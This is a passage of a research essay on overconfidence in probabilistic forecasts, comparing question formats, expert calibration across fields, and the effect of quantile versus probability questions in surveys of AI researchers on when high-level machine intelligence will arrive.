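To avoid this problem, Hu and Simmons measured everyone's confidence in the same way. In one of their ten experiments, 583 fans of American football predicted how many points a team would score. Some then spread probability over eight bins, some gave a 90% range and some did neither. Everyone then said how likely their prediction was to be within five points of the score, and decided whether to bet a 20-cent bonus on it. If filling in the bins had made people less sure, they would have given lower probabilities and bet less often. The ten experiments asked about sports results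 or other people's preferences. Filling in the bins usually made people more confident, and sometimes made no difference. Hu and Simmons, who had expected the opposite, concluded that spreading probability around a prediction tends to reinforce belief in it.

The two sets of results are compatible. Hu and Simmons measured how sure people were of a best guess, while Haran and colleagues measured how often an interval contained the truth. The width of a person's 90% range was almost unrelated to their willingness to bet on their prediction, with a correlation of −0.05. The correlation was only slightly stronger for widths calculated from bins, at −0.11. A format can therefore change the published interval without making anyone less sure. That may still be an improvement for a reader who uses only the interval. But if the extra width comes from a reluctance to leave bins empty, it will depend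 on the number of bins.

### How the choice of bins pulls the answer

Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, found that people's answers lean towards giving every bin the same probability, which is 25% with four bins and 10% with ten. People seem to start from an even split and adjust it using what they know, but not by enough.

In the kitchen robot example, the forecaster believes there is a 10% chance of arrival by the end of 2030, 40% from 2031 to 2036, 40% from 2037 to 2050 and 10% later. If the survey has a bin for each of these periods and her answers move a fifth of the way towards an even split, she will report 13%, 37%, 37% and 13%. Her probability for 2031 to 2050 falls from 80% to 74%, which makes her distribution a little wider.

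Suppose the survey designer replaces the first bin with four bins, for 2027, 2028, 2029 and 2030, making seven in all. An even split would then put four sevenths of the probability, or 57%, before the end of 2030. With the same pull toward an even split, she reports a 19% chance of arrival by then, up from 13%. If the designer had instead kept one early bin and divided the years after 2050 into four, her reported chance of a late arrival would have risen to 19%. Her beliefs about robots are the same in each case. The number of bins can affect how wide a forecast is, and their position can make it too early or too late.

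Haran and colleagues saw a similar effect when they varied the bins in the Washington experiment. People with ten bins gave some probability to 4.2 of them on average. People with twenty bins, each half as wide, used 6.4. They would have needed about 8.5 to cover the same range of temperatures, so their answers covered only three quarters as much of the scale. The size of the bins mattered more than the length of the scale. With 10°F bins, 90% intervals were about 33°F wide whether the scale spanned 100°F or 200°F. Narrower bins did not lower the hit rate by a statistically significant amount, but the groups were small.

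Bins can also widen an interval simply because they are wider than the person's uncertainty. Someone who is certain that Lyndon Johnson was first elected president in 1964 can only put 100% on the 1960s. The researchers then calculate a 90% interval about nine years wide, although that person would have given a single year if asked for a range. This may account for a small part of the difference in the presidents experiment.

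The tendency to split probability evenly across bins counteracts overprecision, so some of the good hit rates from bins may be due to two errors partly cancelling out. The errors don't cancel completely, since participants in the first experiment by Soll and colleagues also used bins and were still overconfident. When they had no extra information, their overconfidence ranged from 7 percentage points for temperatures to 14 for commuting times. Two of the three experiments by Haran and colleagues used temperatures, so they may show bins at their best.

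Soll and colleagues warn that their measure of how concentrated a distribution is depends on the number of bins and on where the open-ended ones begin. They mostly used the US Census Bureau's existing categories, which at least prevented them from picking bins that suited their hypothesis. There are no official categories for the arrival of HLMI, so a survey designer has to invent them.

### Asking for years or asking for probabilities

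AI surveys mostly use either quantile questions or probability questions. In the Pittsburgh experiment, the same people answered in two similar formats, giving quantiles as separate bounds and probabilities for bins. The average widths were almost equal, at 33°F for the bounds and 32°F for the bins, but the hit rates were 74% and 88%. One likely reason is that the quantile intervals varied nearly twice as much in width from person to person, which lowers the hit rate.

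Zhu and Ma (2024), however, found quantile answers more reliable than probability answers. The two findings don't conflict, because reliability is different from calibration. A reliable answer contains little random noise, so the same person would give much the same answer again. If the kitchen robot forecaster names 2050 as her 90% quantile in both January and March, her answers are reliable. But she is badly calibrated if half of the milestones she forecasts arrive after her 90% quantiles. Another forecaster might be well calibrated but unreliable, naming 2045 in January and 2060 in March.

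Removing all the noise from forecasts would not correct any systematic narrowness in their ranges. So preferring quantile questions for their reliability is not evidence that they give ranges of the right width.

For AI forecasts, reliability is also much easier to check than calibration. A survey team can ask the same researchers twice within a few months and compare the answers, but to check calibration it has to wait to see whether the milestones are reached.

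Judging one person's calibration takes many questions, even when the answers are known. Dharmarathne, Hanea and Robinson (2022), in *Are Experts Well-Calibrated?*, note that studies of experts usually have fewer than 20 questions with known answers. The simplest test is whether the hit rate exactly matches the stated confidence, but a perfectly calibrated expert often fails it. If she gives 80% intervals, her chance of exactly eight hits out of ten is only 30%, and her chance of exactly forty out of fifty is only 14%, so the test gets harder to pass with more questions. Dharmarathne and colleagues propose testing whether the hit rate is close enough to the stated level, but find that this also needs more questions than experts will usually answer.

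Researchers comparing formats get around this by pooling many people's answers, as in the table below. Figures from the same experiment are the safest to compare, because questions and participants differ between experiments. The table omits judged ranges because judging a range changes its stated confidence but not its hit rate.

| Format | Stated confidence | Hit rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
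| One range | 80% | 39% | Soll and Klayman |
| Two separate bounds | 80% | 57% | Soll and Klayman |
| Two bounds, direct test | 80% | 51% | Soll and Klayman |
| Two bounds and a median, direct test | 80% | 59% | Soll and Klayman |
| Invention years, with or without a median | 80% | 42% | Soll and Klayman |
| Expert intervals in the four-step studies | 80% | 68% | Speirs-Bridge and colleagues |
| One range, Pittsburgh temperature | 90% | 74% | Haran and colleagues |
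| Two separate bounds, Pittsburgh temperature | 90% | 74% | Haran and colleagues |
| Bins, Pittsburgh temperature | 90% | 88% | Haran and colleagues |
| One range, election years | 90% | 54% | Haran and colleagues |
| Bins, election years | 90% | 77% | Haran and colleagues |

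## Whether experts forecasting in other fields are overconfident

Most people in the experiments on question format answered questions outside their own field and had little to lose by being wrong. AI researchers know their field, and some have reputations that depend on their predictions. If knowledge, stakes or practice eliminated overprecision, the laboratory results would be a poor guide to forecasts of AI timelines.

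### What knowledge changes

McKenzie and colleagues gave 92 students at the University of California, San Diego and 43 information technology professionals the same 40 questions, half about the university and half about the IT industry. Each group served as experts on its own subject and novices on the other, so differences in age or education between the groups couldn't be mistaken for an effect of expertise. Everyone answered with ranges meant to have a 90% chance of containing the correct answer. They had read beforehand that they should expect about four of their 40 ranges to miss it.

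On questions with percentages as answers, such as the share of American households with an internet connection, the experts' ranges contained the answer 44% of the time and the novices' 41%, a difference small enough to be chance. The experts knew more, and the middles of their ranges were closer to the truth. That should have raised their hit rate, but their ranges were also narrower, which lowered it by about as much. For example, a person whose typical error falls from 20 points to 10 can halve the width of her ranges and still miss just as often.

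On questions about quantities, such as the number of computers shipped in a year, the experts had a slightly higher hit rate than the novices, 43% against 36%. Their ranges were again better centred, but this time no narrower than the novices'. McKenzie and colleagues suspect the size of the numbers caused the gap. The answers about the IT industry averaged over 27 billion, and the students may have struggled to give wide enough ranges for such figures.

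Earlier studies of other professions had mixed results. Advertising, petroleum and money management professionals gave 90% and 95% ranges for questions about their own fields, but only 40% to 60% of the ranges contained the true value. When professional currency forecasters predicted exchange rates a day or a week ahead, 40% to 56% of their ranges contained the true value, no better than for well-informed amateurs. Auditors did far better, with 93% of their 98% ranges for account balances containing the true value, and their 50% and 80% ranges were, if anything, too wide. But the researchers had trained the auditors in detail on probability distributions and let them revise their answers, so the results may be due more to the training than to the auditors' professional experience.

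People who consult experts tend to overestimate their hit rates. McKenzie and colleagues asked 136 other students to guess the hit rates for the percentage questions. The students guessed 48% for novices, which was close to the actual rate, and 75% for experts, which was 31 points too high.

### Years of practice

Forecasting as part of a job is different from answering a quiz about one's own industry. Chief financial officers have to think about the stock market regularly, and they can find out within a year how a one-year forecast turned out. Carrier Management (2013) describes a study by the finance professors Ben-David, Graham and Harvey of more than 13,300 forecasts of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, from ten years of quarterly surveys. The finance chiefs gave ranges that should have contained the actual return about 80% of the time, but the ranges contained it less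 than a third of the time, according to Moore, in *When Less Confidence Leads to Better Results*. If the ranges were well centred and errors followed a normal curve, the ranges needed to be about three times as wide to reach 80%.

The number of forecasts makes this evidence look stronger than it is. Everyone who answered in the same quarter was forecasting the same return, so ten years of surveys cover only about forty returns. Even those overlap, because one-year periods that start three months apart share nine months. A single crash that nobody foresaw could make the actual return fall outside hundreds of the forecast ranges.

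*Learning to be overprecise* (2024) covers a longer period, with over 40,000 forecast ranges from finance professionals in the ZEW Financial Market Survey over 20 years. Their ranges were too narrow throughout. The participants widened their ranges after a miss and narrowed them after a hit, but these adjustments weren't enough to make them well calibrated, and the group as a whole showed no sign of learning. The explanation that fitted best was self-attribution bias, the habit of crediting successes to skill and blaming failures on luck, which gives forecasters little reason to widen their ranges after a miss.

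McKenzie and colleagues mention another obstacle. Forecasters can find out right away whether a listener thinks their range is narrow enough to be useful, but they may wait years to learn whether it contained the answer. For a forecast of high-level machine intelligence, the wait could be decades.

### Economists and the distance of the forecast

The Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia's Survey of Professional Forecasters asks economists every quarter to forecast output growth, inflation and other figures. For some of these, the economists assign probabilities to ranges, such as inflation between 2.5% and 2.9%. Campbell and Moore analysed 16,559 forecasts going back to 1968 in *Overprecision in the Survey of Professional Forecasters*, and The Irish Times' *Professional forecasters can't forecast* (2024) reports their main results. On average, the economists were 53% confident of being right,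 but they were right 23% of the time. When they were 100% confident, they were right only two-thirds of the time.

Psychology & Psychiatry Journal's *Study Results from University of California Berkeley Update Understanding of Psychology* (2024) notes little evidence of optimism in the forecasts, so a consistent lean towards good or bad news is an unlikely explanation for many of these misses.

Part of the gap may come from looking only at the bin that a forecaster rates most likely. Suppose an economist gives two bins a 40% chance each in her own mind, but her answers are a little erratic and she writes 45% for one and 35% for the other. A researcher who takes the higher figure will record 45% confidence in a bin that the economist believes has a 40% chance. This happens with anyone whose answers contain random noise, though only a great deal of noise would produce a gap of 30 points.

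Marco Del Negro, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, avoids this problem in Liberty Street Economics' *Are Professional Forecasters Overconfident?* (2024) by using the whole distribution. He took individual forecasts from 1982 to 2022, fitted a distribution to each economist's bins and calculated its variance, which is the squared error the economist should expect. He then divided the actual squared error by that variance. The ratio should average 1 if forecasters judge their uncertainty correctly, and a higher average means overconfidence.

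For forecasts between one and two years ahead, the ratio was between 2 and 4 for both output growth and inflation. Because the ratio uses squared errors, a ratio of 4 means that the distributions were half as wide as they should have been. On a normal curve, an 80% interval would then contain the outcome about 48% of the time, compared with about 64% for a ratio of 2. For forecasts less than a year ahead, the average ratio was below 1, so the economists were more accurate than they thought.

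Del Negro found the same pattern when he left out the COVID period, but the margins of error are large. The overconfidence about output growth is statistically clear only for forecasts more than six quarters ahead. For inflation, the 90% interval around the ratio included 1 at every forecast horizon. The method for fitting a curve to the bins also made a big difference, especially for the longer forecasts.

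His results don fully agree with those of Campbell and Moore, who found a large gap overall. They used a different measure and a longer period, and an average over all forecasts can hide a difference between near and distant ones. Del Negro's comparison is still useful for AI timelines because the same kind of economist answers the same kind of question for both near and distant forecasts, with the same professional reasons to be careful. Format and expertise therefore can't easily explain why overconfidence appears only in the longer-range forecasts.

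He suggests that economists start from different views of how the economy works, and that these views matter more the further ahead they forecast. New data can correct a poor forecast for a quarter that is already partly over, but they help much less with a forecast two years out. If that is right, the biggest risk in a long-range forecast is that the forecaster's view of the economy is wrong, and a probability distribution based on that view will leave this risk out.

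Forecasts about politics show a similar difference. In the psychologist Philip Tetlock's long-running study of political experts, overconfidence averaged 12 percentage points. It was over 20 points when experts made long-term forecasts in their own field, and about 3 points when people made short-term forecasts outside their own field. Because these two sets of forecasts differed in both time horizon and expertise, we can't tell how much each contributed to the gap.

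### A new disease and cheaper energy

Economists have decades of past growth and inflation figures, but in April 2020 experts on COVID-19 had only a few months of data. That month, for *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?*, Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter (2021) asked 140 British experts and 2,086 other British adults to predict four figures for the end of 2020, and to give a range for each that they thought had a 75% chance of containing the answer.

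| Question | Experts' hit rate | Other adults with high numeracy | All other adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK deaths | 36% | 16% | 10% |
| UK infections | 40% | 12% | 8% |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, worldwide | 42% | 10% | 10% |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, UK | 57% | 27% | 20% |

Unlike in the IT industry quiz, the experts here were much better calibrated than everyone else. Laypeople may have had the same trouble as the students who had to estimate figures in the billions, and some said they found the instructions hard to follow.

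Some of the experts' forecasts missed because they were centred too far from the correct answer. Their median forecast was 30,000 deaths in the UK, and the official count was 75,346. But their median for the worldwide fatality rate was about twice the later estimate, so they didn't simply think the disease was milder than it was. Four questions about one pandemic are also a small sample, and experts who shared a mistaken assumption, such as one about lockdowns, would have missed together. The "experts" were volunteers from social media, more of them statisticians than epidemiologists, and the correct answers to three of the questions are themselves estimates. The results are better evidence about how experts do in a new situation than about the exact size of their overconfidence.

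Forecasts of energy costs are closer to forecasts of AI, because they concern how quickly a technology improves. *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) compares experts' forecasts with those of simple statistical models. Some of the models extend the past fall in cost over time, and others assume that costs fall by a steady percentage each time the total amount built doubles. The researchers checked forecasts as of various past years for six technologies against actual costs in 2019. The models' ranges included the actual costs more often than the experts' ranges did, and the middle of the models' forecasts was closer to the actual costs. For costs in 2030, the experts' ranges were generally narrower than the models'.

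Nearly all the forecasts of 2019 costs, from experts and models alike, underestimated progress. Meng and colleagues think the likely cause was a change across the whole energy sector, as policies and market forces pushed costs down faster than before. The misses were therefore partly due to forecasts centred on costs that were too high. The experts' ranges may also have been too narrow, and the models' ranges allowed for the surprise better.

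### Forecasters who came close to good calibration

The best evidence that people can forecast without much overconfidence comes from the Good Judgment Project, a team in a forecasting tournament sponsored by an American intelligence research agency. In *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017) analysed 494,552 forecasts made by 2,860 volunteers over three years. The volunteers gave a probability for each possible answer to questions such as whether the United Nations General Assembly would recognise a Palestinian state by a certain date. On average they were 65.4% sure of the outcome they thought most likely, and it occurred 63.3% of the time.

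The project randomly assigned volunteers to work alone or in online teams of about fifteen, and to receive an hour of training or none. The training taught them to check how often similar events had happened, average several opinions, use statistical models where they could, and watch for biases, including overconfidence and excessive caution. They also took a test in which they stated their confidence in their answers and then saw how accurate they had been.

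| Group | Average confidence | Correct | Overconfidence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 64.9% | 60.7% | 4.3 |
| Alone, with training | 63.5% | 61.5% | 2.0 |
| Team, no training | 65.8% | 62.9% | 2.8 |
| Team, with training | 64.3% | 63.6% | 0.7 |

An hour of training mainly made people less confident, and its benefit lasted the whole forecasting year, which surprised the researchers. Teamwork mainly made people more accurate. Years of experience in the tournament made no significant difference to calibration, and people who rated themselves as experts on a question were not reliably better calibrated on it.

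Even these forecasters were overconfident when they made extreme forecasts. They called an outcome certain in 7.8% of their forecasts, and 84% of those outcomes occurred. Forecasts they made with 95% confidence came true 90% of the time. Extreme forecasts were least accurate when made soon after a question opened.

Moore and colleagues say they can't explain why the forecasters did so well. Even those who worked alone without training were overconfident by only about 4 points, less than half the 9 points that a review of earlier studies had found. Everyone received regular scores. If this feedback were the reason, calibration should have improved with experience, but it was good from the start. The volunteers were unusually well educated and motivated, and they could skip any question they didn't want to answer. They also had little to gain from bold claims, unlike experts who appear in the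 media or sell books.

These forecasts were also all short-term by the standards of AI timelines. The questions stayed open for 114 days on average and generally concerned events less than a year away, and people could update their forecasts as news came in.

### Whether the format made the difference

The volunteers gave probabilities for stated outcomes, while the finance chiefs and the COVID experts produced ranges. Since people are less overconfident when they judge a range than when they produce one, the question format could explain much of the difference between the groups.

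The economists' results suggest that explanation is incomplete. They also give probabilities for outcomes that somebody else has set, and both studies that Moore took part in compare confidence in a favoured outcome with how often it occurs. The gap was 30 points for the economists and 2 for the volunteers, so asking for probabilities is evidently not enough to make people well calibrated.

But two tasks that both ask for probabilities can be very different. About two thirds of the tournament questions had a yes-or-no answer. An economist assigning probabilities to a row of inflation bins has to judge how far off she might be in either direction, which is much closer to giving a range. Soll and colleagues also found overconfidence when people spread probability over bins, so the economists' results fit the laboratory evidence on that format.

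Each probability question in an AI survey has the form of a tournament question, but the answers for three different years together have to describe a whole distribution, as the economists' bins do. The volunteers' good record is therefore some reason to prefer probability questions, but a weak one when those years are decades away.

### Helping experts to think more widely

Perhaps experts give narrow ranges because they consider only the part of a problem they know well. A solar engineer may think hard about cell efficiency but little about subsidies. Savage, Davis and colleagues (2021), in *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts*, propose combining the judgements of technical experts with those of people who understand policy and how technologies spread. In their pilot study, forecasters who were briefed on policy, economic and social factors that could shape a technology's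 future gave wider ranges than those who received no help.

Wider ranges are probably better, since reviews of past technology forecasts often find serious overconfidence. But a pilot study that measures only the width of ranges can't show that they have become the right width, because a briefing that merely confused people might also widen their ranges.

Another approach is to ask experts for inputs to a forecast instead of the final figure. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes work by Sievert and colleagues (2024), who asked experts to rate how complex the parts of an energy technology are and how much each installation needs customising. The researchers then used past data on technologies with similar ratings to estimate how fast costs would fall. When they tested the method on solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, its projected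 ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83% to 100%. The test covers only three technologies, and very wide ranges would overlap with almost any outcome. The method also needs cost data from earlier technologies, and HLMI has no comparable set of predecessors.

### "Will it happen by this date?"

An AI milestone, such as a kitchen robot, could arrive on any day or never, whereas most economic forecasts concern figures released on a known schedule, such as inflation for 2027. Hoga and Lehmann (2026), in *Time preference effects in forecasting*, tested whether this difference affects calibration on Metaculus, an online platform where forecasters earn reputation points for accuracy. They compared 775 questions about scheduled events, such as elections, with 798 questions about events that could happen at any time before a deadline.

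Forecasts for the scheduled events were very well calibrated. Forecasts for the other events were too high, averaging about 79% for events that happened 70% of the time. The difference between the two kinds of events remained when Hoga and Lehmann compared answers from the same 202 active forecasters and adjusted for question topic.

They attribute this to impatience. A forecaster who gave the kitchen robot a high probability gets her points as soon as it arrives, while one who gave it a low probability has to wait for the deadline to pass without it. Someone who values early rewards more than late ones therefore does best by exaggerating the chance of arrival. Let p be her real probability that the robot arrives before the deadline, q her probability that it arrives early, and r the fraction by which she values an early reward above a late one. In a simple version with one early date and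 one late date, her best answer is (p + qr)/(1 + qr). If p is 50%, q is 20% and she values an early reward 50% more than a late one, she should report about 55%.

The miscalibration is better established than its cause. People may sincerely expect change to come sooner than it does. Hoga and Lehmann argue against a cognitive bias because forecasts were too low when a question asked whether something would *not* happen. That is evidence against a general habit of giving high numbers, but not against sincere overestimation, because someone who overestimates the chance of an event will also underestimate the chance that it doesn't happen.

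Either way, the error is in where the forecasts are centered. Most of the questions closed within a year. Hoga and Lehmann expect the effect to be larger for more distant events, but they couldn't measure this. They suggest it may help explain why forecasts of technological milestones have tended to be too optimistic. The energy forecasts missed in the opposite direction, so neither pattern safely justifies moving a forecast AI date earlier or later.

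### Which conditions AI forecasters have

Good calibration in these studies goes with short horizons, clear outcomes, scores that reward accuracy, and some training in probability. People who forecast next year's AI benchmark results on Metaculus have most of these advantages, while a machine learning researcher who answers ESPAI's question about HLMI has almost none. She may be forecasting thirty years ahead, and nobody can score her answer properly until the date has passed. She does know the field, but in the study of IT professionals such knowledge improved the centres of the ranges and hardly changed the hit rate.

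Her answers about narrower milestones, such as folding laundry, are in between, because some concern the next few years and have a fairly clear outcome. Even if she is well calibrated on those, she may not be on HLMI, since the economists were too cautious about the next few months but overconfident about the following calendar year.

Training is the easiest condition for a survey team to add. An hour of it roughly halved the overconfidence of volunteers who worked alone, a reduction of about two percentage points. But their questions closed within months, and the effect on a forecast for 2060 could be quite different.

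## What question format does in surveys of AI researchers

Some teams that survey AI researchers assign the question format at random, so they can measure how far the answers move when only the format changes. They can't yet tell which format gives ranges of the right width, because most of the AI milestones in the surveys have no arrival date to check against. In a quiz about temperatures or election years, by contrast, a researcher can compare formats by counting how often the ranges contain the true answer.

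### The same milestone, seventeen years apart

ESPAI gives quantile questions to a random half of its respondents and probability questions to the rest. The two groups should hold much the same beliefs about AI, so a large gap between their answers almost certainly comes from the format. The probability questions about HLMI cover 10, 20 and 40 years ahead instead of the usual 10, 20 and 50.

Grace and colleagues report that in 2023 the quantile group put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, while the probability group put it 34 years away. Counting from the survey in October 2023, those dates are 2040 and 2057. The published date of 2047 combines the two groups.

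This gap is larger than the change that attracted most attention in the same survey. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, highlights that the HLMI date moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 rounds. The format did not cause that change, because both rounds used the same mix of question formats, and the quantile group's answers alone also moved significantly earlier.

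Comparing ESPAI with older surveys is riskier, because recent surveys before it had used quantile questions only. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, quote one by Sandberg and Bostrom that asked for the years with a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of human-level machine intelligence. The median answer for 50% was 2050. With probability questions it might well have been later, so someone who sets it beside ESPAI's 2061 from the 2016 round could mistake a difference in format for a change of opinion. (ESPAI's definition was also more demanding than those of most earlier surveys, which should have pushed its date back too.)

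The effect has appeared in every round for which results by format are known. In the 2016 round, Grace and colleagues found it in all their prediction questions. They also used a regression to predict the logarithm of each person's median waiting time for HLMI from the question format and personal details such as seniority and region. The coefficient for quantile questions was −0.34, which means that people who answered them expected a wait about 29% shorter (e^−0.34 ≈ 0.71) than similar people who answered probability questions. The estimate is rough, with a 95% interval running from a wait half as long to one almost the same. The region where people had studied made a bigger difference than the format. Those with undergraduate degrees from North America expected a wait nearly three times as long as those with degrees from Asia.

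In a separate 2019 survey, reported in *Forecasting AI Progress*, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) asked 289 researchers about a slightly easier version of HLMI. They describe the quantile group's timelines as 57% shorter, but their coefficient of −0.57 means the wait was 57% *as long*, or 43% shorter. They also warn that none of their significant regression results would remain significant after correcting for the number of factors they tested. This result would be weak evidence on its own, but it agrees with the other surveys. The 2022 ESPAI round again produced later dates under probability questions, although Grace and colleagues don't give separate figures for that year.

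Question format can even affect whether researchers seem to have changed their minds. Zhang and colleagues resurveyed people who had taken the 2016 survey and got usable HLMI forecasts from 49 of them, each in the same format as before. The change since 2016 was statistically significant among those who answered probability questions (p = 0.03) but not among those who answered quantile questions (p = 0.86). The groups were small, so this difference may be due to chance, but a survey using only one format would have produced only one of these results.

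### Twice as wide, or just as wide

The 50% dates compared so far show where the forecasts are centred, but the spread matters more for overprecision. Adamczewski has published the raw answers from 2023, before any curve fitting, and the table below gives their medians.

| Milestone | Quantile questions: years until a 10%, 50% and 90% chance | Probability questions: chance within each period |
|---|---|---|
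| HLMI | 5, 20 and 50 years | 10% in 10 years, 30% in 20, 50% in 40 |
| FAOL | 40, 70 and 100 years | 0% in 10 years, 2% in 20, 10% in 50 |

Asking for probabilities instead of quantiles doubled the spread of the HLMI forecasts, measured as the time between the 10% and 50% points. In the quantile answers, the chance of HLMI reached 10% at year 5 and 50% at year 20, a gap of 15 years. In the probability answers, it reached 10% at year 10 and 50% at year 40, a gap of 30 years.

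But measured as a ratio, the spread is the same in both formats, because 20 is four times 5 and 40 is four times 10. The probability format doubled every waiting time. Whether the format changed the spread or only moved the dates therefore depends on whether the spread is measured in years or as a ratio. Years are more natural for someone deciding how long to keep a pension fund in cash, and ratios for a forecaster who thinks, "it could take half as long as I expect, or twice as long".

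Neither measure shows that probability questions correct overprecision. If a format widens a range in both directions, the new range contains the old one, so its hit rate can't fall. But the probability range of 10 to 40 years doesn't contain the quantile range of 5 to 20 years. It would include HLMI if it arrived after 30 years, which the quantile range would miss, but not if it arrived after 8 years, which the quantile range would include.

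These figures are also medians across different people, and the gap between two medians can differ greatly from the gap in a typical person's answers. Suppose three researchers give their 10% and 50% points as 4 and 7 years, 5 and 50 years, and 18 and 20 years. The medians are 5 and 20 years, exactly as in the survey, which suggests a gap of 15 years. Yet for two of the three researchers, the gap is three years or less. Someone looking for overprecision would worry about those two, but couldn't detect them from the medians alone.

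The probability answers also have a gap at the late end. The median respondent gave only a 50% chance by the last year offered, so these answers don't show how much later the typical respondent would put the 90% point. If the doubling continued, that point would be 100 years away, compared with 50 in the quantile format, but this is a guess. In practice, the missing part comes from a fitted curve. The doubling also doesn't hold in every case. For FAOL, the 10% point is 40 years away in one format and 50 in the other, a difference of only a quarter.

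The answers about retail salespeople show part of the late end of the curve, because respondents expected machines to be able to do that job sooner. In the probability group, the median chance that machines could do it by 2043 was 50%, while about 85% of the quantile group gave an earlier date for 50%. The probability group's median for 2073 was 90%, and more than 85% of the quantile group gave an earlier date for 90%. At both points, the typical answer from the probability group would have been unusually late in the quantile group.

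People disagreed widely within each format too. In the probability group, the middle half of the answers for 2043 ran from 30% to 90%. Format is one source of the differences between published forecasts, but most of the disagreement would remain if every survey used the same format.

### What the laboratory would have predicted

In laboratory studies, people are less overconfident when they judge values chosen by someone else than when they produce their own. A quantile question asks respondents to produce a year, while a probability question gives them a year to judge. Quantile questions should therefore give narrower distributions than probability questions, and for HLMI they do when width is measured in years.

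The rest of the pattern doesn't fit overprecision. If quantile questions only narrowed people's distributions around the same centre, the two groups would give the same 50% date, and the quantile group's 10% date would be later than the other group's, because narrowing pulls both ends inwards. It was earlier, at 5 years instead of 10. Question format mainly shifts HLMI forecasts (a location effect), and research on overprecision gives no particular reason to expect that.

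The pull towards an even split between bins doesn't explain the gap between the two groups either. The three fixed years divide the future into four periods, so an even split would give cumulative answers of 25%, 50% and 75%. A line through the quantile group's median answers gives roughly 25% within 10 years, 50% within 20 and nearly 80% within 40. If the probability group held the same beliefs, a pull towards an even split would hardly have changed its answers, but the group answered 10%, 30% and 50%.

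Perhaps quantile questions produce earlier dates because they assume the milestone will arrive. Someone who thinks there is a 20% chance that machines will never do every task cannot truthfully answer "in how many years will the chance be 90%?" She can only enter an enormous number or ignore her doubt. A few respondents seem to have entered enormous numbers, since the *mean* answer for the 90% point for HLMI was about 457,000 years. Respondents to probability questions can express the same doubt by keeping their percentages low.

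In May 2024, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues asked 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults when an AI system would have subjective experience, meaning a point of view of its own with perceptions and feelings (*Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, 2025). Some respondents got quantile questions and others got probability questions. Unlike in ESPAI, the format made no significant difference to the median dates (p = 0.88). With about 1,400 respondents, the survey would probably have detected an effect as large as ESPAI's. The researchers mention that the lack of a "never" option may have led to earlier dates.

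The raw answers differ at the late end. The AI researchers' median year for a 90% chance was 2100, but those asked for probabilities gave a median chance of only 70% by 2100. At the early end the formats roughly agree. The quantile answers were 10% by 2030 and 50% by 2050, which implies about 20% by 2034, and the probability answer for 2034 was 25%. This is much closer to what we would expect from laboratory studies, with a similar centre and a longer tail in the probability format. It also fits the idea about "never", because doubts about whether something will happen at all should lower the late percentages most. However, the result may not carry over to milestones, because subjective experience is not a capability and its arrival would be far harder to recognise than that of a robot that can wash dishes.

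The largest format effect in the laboratory came from splitting one range question into separate questions about each bound, which raised hit rates considerably in some experiments. None of the surveys of AI researchers described here seems to have tested this by giving a random half of its respondents a plain range question, such as "between which two years are you 80% sure HLMI will arrive?" Both of the formats they use ask for three separate points. If AI researchers behave like the people in the experiments, their answers in these formats should be less narrow than the ranges they would give to a plain range question. The modest effect of format on spread in ESPAI therefore doesn't show that AI researchers are unaffected by format, because ESPAI compares two of the better ways of asking.

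### The years a survey offers

The years named in a probability question may also influence the answers. A respondent asked how likely a milestone is within 10, 20 and 50 years may conclude that the survey team considers these plausible times for it to arrive, and adjust her answers accordingly. If so, asking about nearer years should produce earlier forecasts.

Zhang and colleagues did ask about nearer years in 2019, though not to test this idea. For narrow milestones such as writing a bestselling novel, their survey asked about 1, 5 and 10 years ahead, while the 2016 survey had asked about 10, 20 and 50. They found that forecasts for 13 of the 18 shared milestones had moved earlier. The forecast for the bestseller moved by about 25 years, and the forecast for matching the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for undergraduates, moved by 29.

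Progress in AI is an obvious alternative explanation, since language models improved a great deal in those three years. The change in wording should also have made the dates later, because in 2016 a milestone counted once it was feasible for a leading laboratory, but in 2019 somebody had to have achieved it and made it public.

One result hints that the choice of years may have mattered. Among the people who took both surveys, those with quantile questions, which contain no years, gave later dates for the milestones in 2019 than in 2016 (p = 0.041). The stricter wording could account for that, but if progress in AI had brought everyone's expectations forward by decades, these people should have given earlier dates too. Zhang and colleagues couldn't run the same test on the probability group because the years had changed. Only 41 returning people answered about milestones in either format,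 so the result is little more than a reason to run a proper test. A survey could test this directly by offering 1, 5 and 10 years to one random group and 10, 20 and 50 to another.

The years a question asks about also limit what the answers can show. If the kitchen robot forecaster expected her robot in thirty years, she would answer a question about the next 1, 5 and 10 years with three small percentages, which would show almost nothing about how sure she was of her thirty-year estimate. A question about 10, 20 and 50 years would show more of her curve, but would be too coarse for a milestone she expected within three years.

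### Which format to believe

After the 2016 round, Grace and colleagues wrote that earlier research gave no clear guidance about which question format leads to more accurate forecasts. They still did not know after the 2023 round. They give the two formats equal weight in the published forecast.

Averaging the two groups' answers is reasonable when we don't know which is better, but it doesn't remove the error. The combined 2023 forecast puts a 50% chance of HLMI 24 years away. If the quantile group's 17 years is the better estimate, the published date is 7 years too late. If the probability group's 34 years is better, it is 10 years too early. Both groups could also be wrong in the same direction, and then averaging wouldn't help.

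Grace and colleagues treat sensitivity to question format as evidence that the forecasts are inaccurate. If a seemingly unimportant change to a question moves the answers a long way, even the average answer to either version is a poor guide. Adamczewski mentions a stronger interpretation, that expert opinion on these dates is "undefined or unstable" and that respondents partly make it up in response to the question. ESPAI can't show how far this is true of any one person, because each respondent sees only one format. Asking the same people in both formats a few weeks apart would show whether individuals contradict themselves, as the difference between the groups suggests.

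The laboratory evidence is a modest reason to prefer probability questions when the concern is the width of people's forecasts. It doesn't help with choosing between 2040 and 2057, because nobody has shown which format better centres forecasts of unprecedented events.

### All tasks or all occupations

The largest wording effect in ESPAI is the gap between HLMI and FAOL. These are the dates by which the combined forecasts gave each a 50% chance, according to Grace and colleagues:

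| Round | HLMI | FAOL | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
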